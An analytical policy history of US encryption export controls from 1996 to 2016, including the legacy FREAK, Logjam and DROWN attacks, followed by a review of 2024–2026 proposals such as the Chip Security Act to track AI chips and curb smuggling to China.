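The best evidence against the industry's case comes from the 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA. Commerce officials asked staff at 31 American embassies about local demand and market shares. They also sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies, but only 36 replied. William Reinsch, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, described the results to the Senate that July.

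American companies made the overwhelming majority of general-purpose programs with encryption, such as word processors and databases, and had few viable foreign competitors. Customers chose these programs for their main functions, and most accepted whatever encryption came with them. The effect of the controls on these companies had therefore been "minimal so far", as Reinsch (1996) put it in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*.

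Companies that sold only security products were worse off. A weakened version of such a product was hardly worth selling, so many of these companies stayed in the American market while British, German and Israeli companies competed for customers elsewhere. Those that stayed could not estimate their losses because they had never marketed abroad. Encryption software made up only 1% to 3% of the software market at the time.

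The NSA was not a neutral author, and the researchers finished their work in July 1995, before Brokat had its first large customers. But the low response to the questionnaire also weakens the industry's case. Most companies that said the rules were ruining them did not use the chance to prove it with figures, and Reinsch concluded that many were unwilling or unable to quantify the harm.

The study also found that American and foreign export controls were slowing the growth of the international encryption market. Officials presented this as a drawback, though it was what the NSA wanted the controls to do. As late as 2001, the U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

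Industry groups published much more alarming numbers. The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies, forecast that the export rules would cost American companies up to 30% of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000, according to Bloomberg Business News' *Scrambled software gets an OK* (1996). That would be $60 billion, ten thousand times Brokat's 1997 revenue. The comparison is a little unfair, because the forecast covered whole computer systems, and a customer who needs strong encryption may reject an entire system that lacks it. But foreign companies would have needed to sell an enormous number of complete systems for the forecast to come true, and the known beneficiaries mostly sold security software.

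Nobody seems to have measured the losses afterward. The forecast also assumed rules that the government relaxed in 1996, 1998 and at the start of 2000, so we cannot tell what ten more years of 40-bit exports would have done. American companies kept their lead under the actual rules, and in 2016 they still made the most widely used encryption products.

US companies did lose some business, although nobody calculated the total. The advisory panel explained that a foreign customer might allow only 30 days for bids and require bidders to promise that they would get an export licence. American officials often took 90 days to decide, and sometimes changed their minds about what the policy allowed. German officials could be just as slow with a new product, but German companies knew they would eventually get the licence, so they could make the promise.

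In June 1999 Senator John Kerry, a former prosecutor who had been cautious about relaxing the rules, told the Senate hearing that he had changed his mind. He had hoped the government could slow the spread of encryption and shape demand abroad, but he no longer believed it could do so alone. He read out the new survey's figures but gave no estimate of lost sales.

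## How the export limits were relaxed, and what they left behind, 1996 to 2016

### The advice of 1996

Kerry's change of mind brought him close to the advice the National Research Council had given Congress three years earlier. The council's committee on encryption policy had 16 members, 13 of them with security clearances, and its chairman had been a senior State Department official under Ronald Reagan. Diffie and Landau recall that many opponents of the government's policy expected the committee to side with the government. Instead, the members concluded that encryption would inevitably become widespread and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. They opposed any law against making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States.

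For exports, the National Research Council advised the government to relax its controls gradually and keep some of them:

- Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES products as easily as 40-bit ones.
- They should be able to sell stronger products to approved foreign companies that agreed to hand over decrypted text in response to a lawful request.
- For everything else, officials should presume that they would grant a licence unless they had a good reason to refuse.
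- Companies using the easier terms should give the government full technical details of their products, including source code if necessary.

The remaining controls were meant to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust. The committee admitted that if foreigners generally used DES, the agencies would be less likely to decrypt the messages that mattered. But it preferred that foreigners buy American products with DES rather than foreign products with stronger encryption.

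The committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only highly motivated and well-funded organisations could break it. EFF broke it two years later. The committee was more perceptive about marketing, noting that customers who compare two versions of a product treat the stronger one as the normal level of security and the weaker one as inferior. This is roughly what happened to DES once 128-bit browsers existed.

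The advice had no obvious effect on policy at first. The government's offer that autumn to relax limits on DES exports depended on key recovery plans, a condition the committee had not proposed.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress began introducing bills in 1996 to reduce the administration's discretion over encryption exports. Later versions were called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. According to Diffie and Landau, none came close to having the votes to override President Clinton's promised veto, but support grew each year. In 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it and was on its way to the floor.

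The administration objected to SAFE, and to the Senate bill on which Kerry had spoken, mainly because they would have ended two procedures it considered essential: the technical review of a product before export and the seller's report on where the product had gone. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said SAFE would make only spies safe.

### Source code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written a cipher called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code online. He argued that the government could not require a licence to publish it, because the First Amendment generally forbids officials to require permission to speak. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech and, later that year, that the State Department's licensing rules were invalid. When Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department, Bernstein continued the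 case against the new rules.

Bernstein won again in the appeals court in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The ruling was about source code, which programmers write partly for each other to read, so it gave little direct help to companies that wanted to sell finished programs abroad.

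The victory lasted only until 30 September 1999, when the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The panel never did, because the government changed its rules a few months later and persuaded the court that the dispute was moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, brought a similar case because he wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his students. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence to post the code online. He lost in 1998, when a judge held that source code was mainly functional. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed that decision, held that the First Amendment does protect source code, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules. The ruling came three months after those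 rules took effect, so it cannot have prompted them. The Supreme Court never decided whether the First Amendment protects source code.

### Exceptions by industry and country

Meanwhile, the government had been relaxing its rules. In July 1998 it made strong encryption easier to export to banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries. That September, when Gore dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, the administration also made strong encryption easier to export to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, whether or not the products had key recovery (White House, *Administration Updates Encryption Policy*, 1998). *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the same change covered insurers, health care providers and online merchants in 42 countries.

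Reinhold objected that these exceptions did nothing for most communications, such as e-mail and telephone calls. The exceptions also made the rules very complicated, because whether a company could export a product now depended on the strength of its encryption and on the customer's industry and country. Hamre later said that such a complex system led to mistakes and security risks.

### The attempt to bind other countries

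The American limits were a one-sided mandate that bound American suppliers but not their foreign competitors. In 1998 the administration tried to change this through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that had replaced the Western allies' Cold War system of export controls. It included Russia and other former members of the Warsaw Pact. The members kept a common list of goods to control, but each issued its own licences.

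The list had a large gap. In principle it covered encryption of any strength, but a general exemption for mass-market software let members export such programs with keys of any length. A German company could therefore sell a boxed 128-bit program abroad if its government used the exemption, while Netscape could not. On 3 December 1998 the members agreed to new terms, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes. (The bureau was the part of the Commerce Department that Reinsch ran.)

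| Product | Before December 1998 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of up to 56 bits | On the control list | Free |
| Mass-market software, up to 64 bits | Exempt | Free |
| Mass-market software, over 64 bits | Exempt | On the control list |
| Mass-market hardware, up to 64 bits | On the control list | Free |
| Software in the public domain | Exempt | Exempt |

The members also removed controls on some consumer goods, such as DVD players and cordless phones, and stopped requiring reports on encryption exports. Most of the changes loosened the controls, but every member now had to control mass-market software with keys of more than 64 bits. Diffie and Landau call this requirement a coup for the Clinton administration. According to Reinhold, Sweden reportedly signed under the threat of trade sanctions.

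However, the agreement only required each state to control the strong products through its own laws. A government could comply by requiring a licence and then granting one to almost everybody. Finland, Ireland, Canada and Germany soon announced they favoured liberal exports. France, which had strictly limited encryption at home, dropped its restrictions on keys of up to 128 bits. Israel and South Africa were not members, and the exemption for public-domain software still let free programs circulate.

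Diffie and Landau think a spying scandal turned Europe against American policy. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network through which the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries intercepted commercial communications, particularly by satellite. Many Europeans concluded that the network was meant to steal business secrets. The American government denied that it passed secret intelligence to American companies, but a former director of the CIA acknowledged in March 2000 that commercial spying was one of the network's purposes. European governments now had reason to want their companies to use encryption that the NSA could not read.

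The scandal probably mattered, and Germany announced its support for strong encryption only two months after the report. But European governments also had a simpler motive, which was that the American limits helped companies such as Brokat. Germany had little reason to give up this advantage at Washington's request, and under Wassenaar it would have received nothing in return.

In June 2000 the European Union decided to end controls on encryption exports between member states and to close trading partners such as the United States. The Clinton administration followed the EU in July, announcing similar terms for exports to its members and eight other countries. Even so, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote in 2001 that U.S. allies "continue to track the U.S. position".

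### What the rule of January 2000 allowed

The administration announced its main change on 16 September 1999, and the new regulation took effect on 14 January 2000. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption with a key of any length to any non-government buyer abroad, except in a few embargoed countries. They could also sell "retail" products, such as web browsers, to governments. Officials decided whether a product was retail by factors such as its sales volume, how the company distributed it, and how much support customers needed.

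A company first had to submit its product for a technical review, but it could start shipping to non-government customers after 30 days unless officials objected. If officials had already reviewed a weaker version, the company only had to send a letter certifying that it had changed nothing but the key length. A company that had been selling 40-bit software could therefore move to 128 bits almost at once.

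The terms for open source code were even easier. A programmer who published encryption code for anyone to use without paying royalties needed no review, and only had to e-mail the bureau the web address or send it a copy of the code. The programmer did not have to check where downloaders lived, and posting the code where somebody in Iran could find it did not count as knowingly exporting to Iran. Foreign companies could build the code into their own products without an American review, and American programmers could help them do it. These terms allowed most of what Bernstein had wanted to do, although he would still have had to notify the government.

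Strong encryption nevertheless remained subject to some controls:

- The government still reviewed most products before export, and companies had to report many of their foreign sales afterwards.
- Foreign governments needed a licence for products that were not retail. High-capacity routers and similar network equipment did not count as retail.
- Telephone and internet companies could buy any product for their ordinary customers, but needed a licence to provide services specifically for a government.
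- The restrictions on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed in force.

These were the controls that mattered most to the NSA. As Diffie and Landau point out, national communications systems are the agency's main targets. The NSA also learned from the reviews how new products worked. At the September briefing, a reporter asked why the government was keeping licences for sales to foreign governments. The commerce secretary began to explain that officials wanted to take account of foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it."

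Licence applications fell quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2000, 37% fewer than the year before, and only 341 the year after, according to its *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The value of approved licences fell from about $1.9 billion to $31 million. Technical reviews became the main form of control, with 983 requests in fiscal 2001, and officials classified nearly 80% of the products they reviewed as retail. Companies still had paperwork to complete. The bureau estimated that its new rule would reduce the annual burden of one of the two sets of forms from 703 hours to 692.

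### Why the government gave way

Officials did not admit that they had given way. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), a reporter asked Attorney General Janet Reno whether the new policy relaxed the restrictions, and she answered, "No." Hamre called it a very different approach. But Reno also conceded that more terrorists and criminals would use encryption as a result, which strongly suggests that the policy did relax the restrictions.

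Hamre objected to a news story that said the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry. He said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new policy and that, as the largest single user of computer networks and as vulnerable as anybody else, it needed strong encryption for itself. He had an obvious interest in not looking defeated, but Diffie and Landau, who had opposed him, give a similar account of the military's needs. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but they would have to pay for custom products as long as the export rules led companies to sell everybody one weak version.

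They also think the intelligence agencies had lost interest in key recovery. Officials had defended it in public by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Over the years their proposals had come to fit the needs of police with a court order, which made them of little use for the NSA's bulk interception. Even police forces did not much like escrowed products. According to an internal government memo quoted by Reinhold, officers were reluctant to use them in patrol car radios, partly because they could cause pauses of up to ten seconds.

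Rachel Chalmers, a technology journalist, was more cynical. She noted that the administration had promised the Defense Department $500 million to develop new surveillance techniques, and concluded that the money had bought off the opponents of encryption exports. Her conclusion is compatible with Hamre's account, because an agency can decide it needs strong commercial encryption and still want money to break other people's encryption.

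Pressure from Congress explains why the change came in September 1999 better than the Defense Department's needs do, since the department had been buying commercial software for years. The SAFE bill was about to reach the House floor, and the administration kept control by changing the regulations itself before Congress could change the law. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. Hamre denied that corporate pressure was behind the decision. The threat from Congress was also limited, because Clinton could have vetoed the bill.

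The courts probably influenced how the new rules treated source code. The government had just lost to Bernstein on appeal when the White House made its announcement, and another loss might have established a constitutional right to publish encryption code. The easy terms for open source greatly reduced that risk. But the ruling cannot explain why the government also relaxed the limits on finished commercial products, which were most of the market.

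The EU decided to liberalise five months after the American rule of January 2000 took effect, too late to be the main cause of that rule. The EU decision clearly caused the further American changes of July 2000. Companies had already warned the bureau that the EU might act, and the January rule included a promise to respond if it did.

Foreign supply is the explanation that matters most to people who use the episode as a precedent, but it was a weaker direct cause than they tend to assume. Officials already knew about PGP and Walker's lists of foreign products in 1996, when Clinton exempted encryption from the foreign-availability rule. If the existence of foreign products had been enough, the limits would have ended years earlier.

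Foreign competition seems to have worked more slowly, by giving American companies grounds for complaint and Congress a reason to listen to them. Diffie and Landau put more weight on the internet, which created a large demand for encryption and made copies harder to stop. They also emphasise open-source software, because a program written by volunteers in many countries has no manufacturer for the government to license. Both pressures came largely from changes in how people used and produced software, and would have grown even without foreign competitors like Brokat.

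### Whether the controls bought time

The controls were only meant to delay strong encryption, and in 1996 the National Research Council thought they had slowed its use around the world. It argued that the rules clearly limited what American companies sold abroad, that more than half of world sales of information technology came from the United States, and that there were few foreign general-purpose programs with encryption to replace the missing American ones.

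Large companies were unlikely to download free encryption software that no reputable seller supported, and most other users kept whatever came with their computers. Microsoft, for example, shipped version 4 of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected many not to bother.

Netscape's two browser editions give a rough idea of the delay, which was about five years. Americans could get the 128-bit edition from the mid-1990s, but most foreigners could not legally get it until 2000. This figure overstates the effect on people who cared about security, because a free add-on called Fortify, which is on Reinhold's list of strong encryption sites, brought the international edition up to full strength. Many Americans also used the weak edition, so the figure probably understates the effect on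 them.

Diffie and Landau wanted the controls abolished, but they accept that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years and that officials were remarkably effective at reducing the use of encryption abroad and at home.

There are two good reasons to be cautious about how much the controls achieved. They could not affect the major powers, which made their own ciphers, and hardly anybody used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal. The National Research Council could not tell how much of the low use abroad was due to the export rules and how much to a general lack of interest in security, but it guessed that both played a part.

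The delay also did harm, some of it accidental. Kerberos, a free program from MIT for checking the identity of computer users, contained a small amount of code for encrypting messages. To be safe, most sites that distributed it removed all of the encryption code, including the part that the identity checks needed, even though the rules were not supposed to restrict identity checks. Outsiders cannot judge whether the intelligence was worth such harm, because the NSA did not publish what it learned from messages that stayed readable.

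The Commerce Department continued to defend the controls after relaxing them. In 2001 it argued that they were effective because there was a core group of suppliers and because the countries with advanced producers mostly shared American security concerns. Both claims were reasonable descriptions of the market. But the Export Administration Act required such an assessment, and the department repeated the wording almost exactly the next year, so the argument looks more like a formality than a new finding.

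By then the controls also had a narrower purpose. They were meant to monitor what companies sold and to restrict sales to certain governments and embargoed countries, and no longer to keep 128-bit encryption from the general public abroad. Even for this narrower purpose, the bureau admitted that it had trouble detecting software sent over the internet and that controls on open-source encryption were harder to enforce. One company, BMC Engineering, told the bureau that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because sellers could not verify who was buying.

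The National Research Council had made a similar distinction between software and hardware. It thought that governments could control encryption hardware about as well as they could control ordinary weapons, and that the American rules had been reasonably effective at containing such hardware.

### The weak ciphers that stayed in servers

When the government relaxed the rules in 2000, it did not require anybody to remove the old export-grade ciphers. Many websites left them on because switching them off might turn away foreign customers with old browsers, and keeping them caused no noticeable problems. OpenSSL, the descendant of Young and Hudson's Australian library, also supported them because it had to communicate with exported American products. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to use these old ciphers to attack people with modern browsers.

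FREAK, an attack made public in March 2015, exploited the old 512-bit limit on public keys. An attacker who controlled part of the network changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and the website replied with a weak 512-bit key. The browser should have rejected the key because it had not requested one, but programming errors in Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's software let it through. The attacker could break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept using the same weak key for days or longer, so breaking it once could expose many visitors. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

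Logjam, two months later, attacked the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Export-grade exchanges used a 512-bit prime number where the earlier toy example used 17, and most websites that still allowed these exchanges used the same prime. After about a week of preparation for that prime, an attacker could break each new connection in a minute or two. Logjam exploited a flaw in the design of the web encryption protocol, so even a browser without programming errors could be vulnerable.

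DROWN, an attack published in March 2016, worked even if the visitor's browser used only strong encryption. It exploited servers that still accepted SSL version 2, Netscape's protocol from 1995, and its 40-bit ciphers. The attacker recorded about a thousand strongly encrypted connections, then sent a long series of altered messages to one of these servers. Each reply depended on a 40-bit secret, which the attacker could find by trying every possibility, and together the replies revealed enough to decrypt one of the recorded connections. The attack took less than eight hours and cost $440 in rented computing. A company with an up-to-date website could still be exposed if an old mail server shared the website's key.

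The researchers scanned the internet to see how many encrypted websites were open to each attack. These figures are for sites whose certificates browsers trusted:

| Attack | What was left over | Share of sites exposed |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 512-bit public keys | 37% |
| Logjam | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman exchanges | 3% |
| DROWN | SSL version 2 and its 40-bit ciphers | 22% |

Logjam affected about 8% of the encrypted sites among the top million. DROWN affected a third of all encrypted websites, counting those without trusted certificates.

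A site could be exposed without ever being attacked. An attacker had to be able to intercept the victim's traffic, and none of the three flaws is known to have led to a large theft. The export rules were also only one of the causes, along with programmers' mistakes and administrators who left obsolete software running for 15 years. But the mistakes behind FREAK would have been harmless if websites had not offered 512-bit keys, which they did because of a limit the government set in 1992 for foreign customers.

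## Proposals to build controls into AI chips, 2024 to 2026

### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep computing power from the Chinese military and from companies that might help it. Both the Biden and Trump administrations have enforced the restrictions, according to *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware). In early December 2026 officials were still considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, but barred sales of its Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling even the H200s it had licences for.

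Nobody can copy a chip the way volunteers copied PGP. A Chinese company that wants forbidden chips has to have each one smuggled in, or rent time on chips in another country.

People disagree about how much smuggling there is. FDD Action (2026), a Washington lobby group that favours a hard line on China, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025, and a Reuters report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that one of the people indicted that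 month was a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer.

As late as October 2026, Nvidia played down the diversion, calling it "insignificant" and "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The diversion may be small compared with China's total computing power, but $1 billion in three months is not small compared with the $2.4 billion that Nvidia's legal business there brought in during its latest quarter. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China.

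The Bureau of Industry and Security, formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, is responsible for catching chip smugglers. Chips often pass through several companies and countries on their way to China, and the bureau has so few resources that tracking them has been almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bureau has no routine way to find out where a chip is once it has left the United States.

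### Four kinds of control

The term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" covers several quite different functions, which both sides of the debate sometimes treat as the same.

| Mechanism | What the chip does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Gives evidence of where it is | One of the methods allowed by a bill before Congress |
| Attestation | Proves which firmware and settings it is running | Mainly a research proposal, as an export control |
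| Renewable licence | Runs only while it holds a valid permit | A research proposal, and a bill that one congressman plans for 2027 |
| Remote disabling | Stops or slows down on command | A research proposal, which no current bill would require |

For attestation, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its firmware and settings and signs it with a private key stored inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the firmware is the approved version. This makes the other controls more trustworthy, because altered firmware could produce false reports, but it does not show where the chip is.

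A renewable licence is a digital permit, signed by the manufacturer or a regulator, that the chip checks before it will work. In research proposals the permit usually covers a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing, after which the owner has to get a new one. The issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its permit. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to prevent unlicensed chips from booting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect.

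Remote disabling, or a kill switch, requires someone to send a command. Geofencing combines remote disabling with location verification, so that a chip stops working outside a permitted area.

These controls pose very different risks to a buyer. A chip that reports its location reveals a little commercial information, and if the report fails, the owner may have to answer questions. If a licence or kill switch fails, a data centre may stop working. A dispute with the US government could also shut it down, as could a criminal who has obtained the signing key.

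### Timing a reply

The location check most often proposed for AI chips does not use GPS, which works badly inside a data centre. It measures how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it at once.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and records how long the answer took.

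The number is random so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The landmark needs no information about what the chip is computing.

Long-distance internet traffic travels almost entirely through optical fibre, in which light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance between the landmark and the chip is:

distance in km = 200 × (reply time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

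If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, and the chip is within 1,000 km.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The fastest possible answer would take 3 milliseconds. Indirect cable routes and network equipment would add delays, but 10 milliseconds should be enough. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. The response time can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China without identifying the chip's city or building.

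With this method, regulators would need more landmarks near borders. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a chip would have to answer a landmark there within 1.5 milliseconds, which is realistic only if the chip is in or near the city.

A quick answer proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. A chip that doesn't answer may be broken, switched off or in a data centre with no internet connection. Failed checks are therefore a reason to ask questions or send an inspector, but regulators could not treat each one as smuggling.

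Location checks would make smuggling harder but would not end it, because people with enough skill and money can defeat them. The checks also do not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and every chip there would still pass the check.

### The Chip Security Act

Tom Cotton, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version with Foster and others. The bill adopted Foster's idea of tracking chips but did not require a mechanism to stop chips from booting without a licence.

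The original *Chip Security Act* (Huizenga, 2025) proposed that the Commerce Department require, within 180 days, that every covered chip have location verification before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had gone to the wrong place or the wrong user, or that somebody had tampered with it.

By July, Huizenga's side was already loosening the Chip Security Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline from 180 days to one year and required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism rather than "outfitted with" one. The second change matters because an inspector's visit can secure a chip without anything being fitted to it. An August draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), meant for that year's defence bill, kept the one-year deadline. The Chip Security Act did not become law that year.

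The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill, gives the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said exporters needed confidence that the chips would not end up with the Chinese military. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

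On 28 June Huizenga submitted another version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The table compares it with his original.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
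| On-site audits | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory within 180 days | Commerce may require reports of failed checks and tampering |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due within one year | Due within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No clause | The bill does not direct Commerce to require them |
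| Waiver to protect American competitiveness | None | Allowed under strict conditions |

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds of acceptable mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic statements from an American company or its subsidiary, or from another firm that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
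- timed signals to a landmark server, using software or firmware
- anything else, alone or in combination, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company with its own data centre in Japan might only have to sign a statement, while a new reseller in Southeast Asia might have to answer timed signals.

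The June text is also a little weaker than the one the committee had passed three months earlier. The committee's version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", and its final rule had to include a duty to report failed checks, according to extracts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). In the June text, the requirement applied only so far as it was consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write, and the final rule "may include" a reporting duty. Commerce could therefore do fairly little to carry out the policy if it did not much want it.

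Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, thinks the timetable is far too slow. If the president signed the June text in late December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and impose the first requirement by the end of the year. The stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. This is consistent with Huizenga's remark about industry feedback, but it is only a guess. Rehman also objects that the "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, whereas some nuclear inspections are. This seems right, though nothing in the text would stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

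The bill applies to chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres, but not to ordinary central processors or chips whose main job is routing network traffic. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States or to factories that only make chips to another company's design. One of the export categories it covers, 5A002.z, is in the encryption section of the control list because many AI chips and servers also encrypt data.

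### Kill switches and foreign competition

The June text lists actions that it does not direct the Commerce Secretary to take, including requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and mandating location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. In practice, timed signals would therefore have to run on software or firmware.

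Supporters emphasize the kill-switch clause. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". This is an overstatement, because a law that does not direct an official to do something may still leave the official free to do it, and the same list preserves all of Commerce's other powers over exports. The clause would also not stop a company from choosing to add a kill switch. An outright ban would do more to reassure a foreign buyer worried about remote shutdown.

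The bill has moved away from disabling chips. The original version directed Commerce to study ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips and to verify what work a chip was doing. Huizenga's later text mentions neither, although Commerce could still examine any method it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

The waiver deals with the possibility that buyers will turn to chips the law does not cover. Every year Commerce would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones. It could waive any of the requirements, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt adequately with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. Commerce would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before issuing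 a waiver.

This is a version of the foreign-availability test from which President Clinton exempted encryption in 1996. The test is hard to pass because a mandate could cost American companies many sales long before the loss threatened national security. But the law would at least require officials to consider foreign competition each year.

Both versions of the bill also ask Commerce whether it could relax its export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms. Supporters argue that the government could then let companies sell sensitive chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia with less fear that somebody would send them on to China. The Clinton administration offered a similar inducement, easier exports for companies that adopted the Clipper chip.

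### Negotiations over the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of smaller bills like to attach them to it. By July 2026 there was a move to add three measures on chips. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported. Besides the Chip Security Act, they were:

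- the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also deals with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres
- the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML

In August three conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the measures in the final bill, but Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. The Chip Security Act's sponsors had presented it in March as a way to carry out the president's AI plan.

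House and Senate leaders agreed to include all three measures despite the opposition. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker to give his approval, on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. As Faisal describes it, the Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so it seems the bill still allows a choice of methods. By 4 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text. Congress had not released it either, so nobody outside the negotiations could be sure that the deadlines, the waiver and the kill-switch clause were the same as in June.

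### The dispute over feasibility and cost

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group of American chip companies that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill shortly before the committee vote. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. The association did not estimate the cost or explain which mechanism it thought might be infeasible.

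Technology trade associations, including the semiconductor group, had made a more detailed case to the committee in July 2025. They argued that nobody had tested location checks on tens of millions of chips or against people trying to evade them, and that a demonstration under controlled conditions would not be enough evidence. Many data centres have little or no internet connection, so their chips could not respond to a landmark server. Chinese companies could also rent computing abroad without moving a chip. The associations wanted NIST, the agency that had issued the Clipper standard, to study and standardise the technology before Congress required it.

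Some of these objections apply better to the original bill than to the later ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the bill does not mandate a specific technology and that periodic on-site audits would suit offline data centres. The later texts also limit the first requirement to techniques feasible on the day the law takes effect. If the industry is right that timed signals cannot work, Commerce could not require them at first and would have to rely on audits and company statements, which would be a reason to expect less from the law.

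The objection about rented computing is correct, and better location checks would not resolve it. The negotiators have addressed it in a different measure, the AI Overwatch Act.

Supporters also have some evidence that the technology works. The independent experts Reuters consulted in May 2025 agreed with Foster that it was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, used something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centres. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

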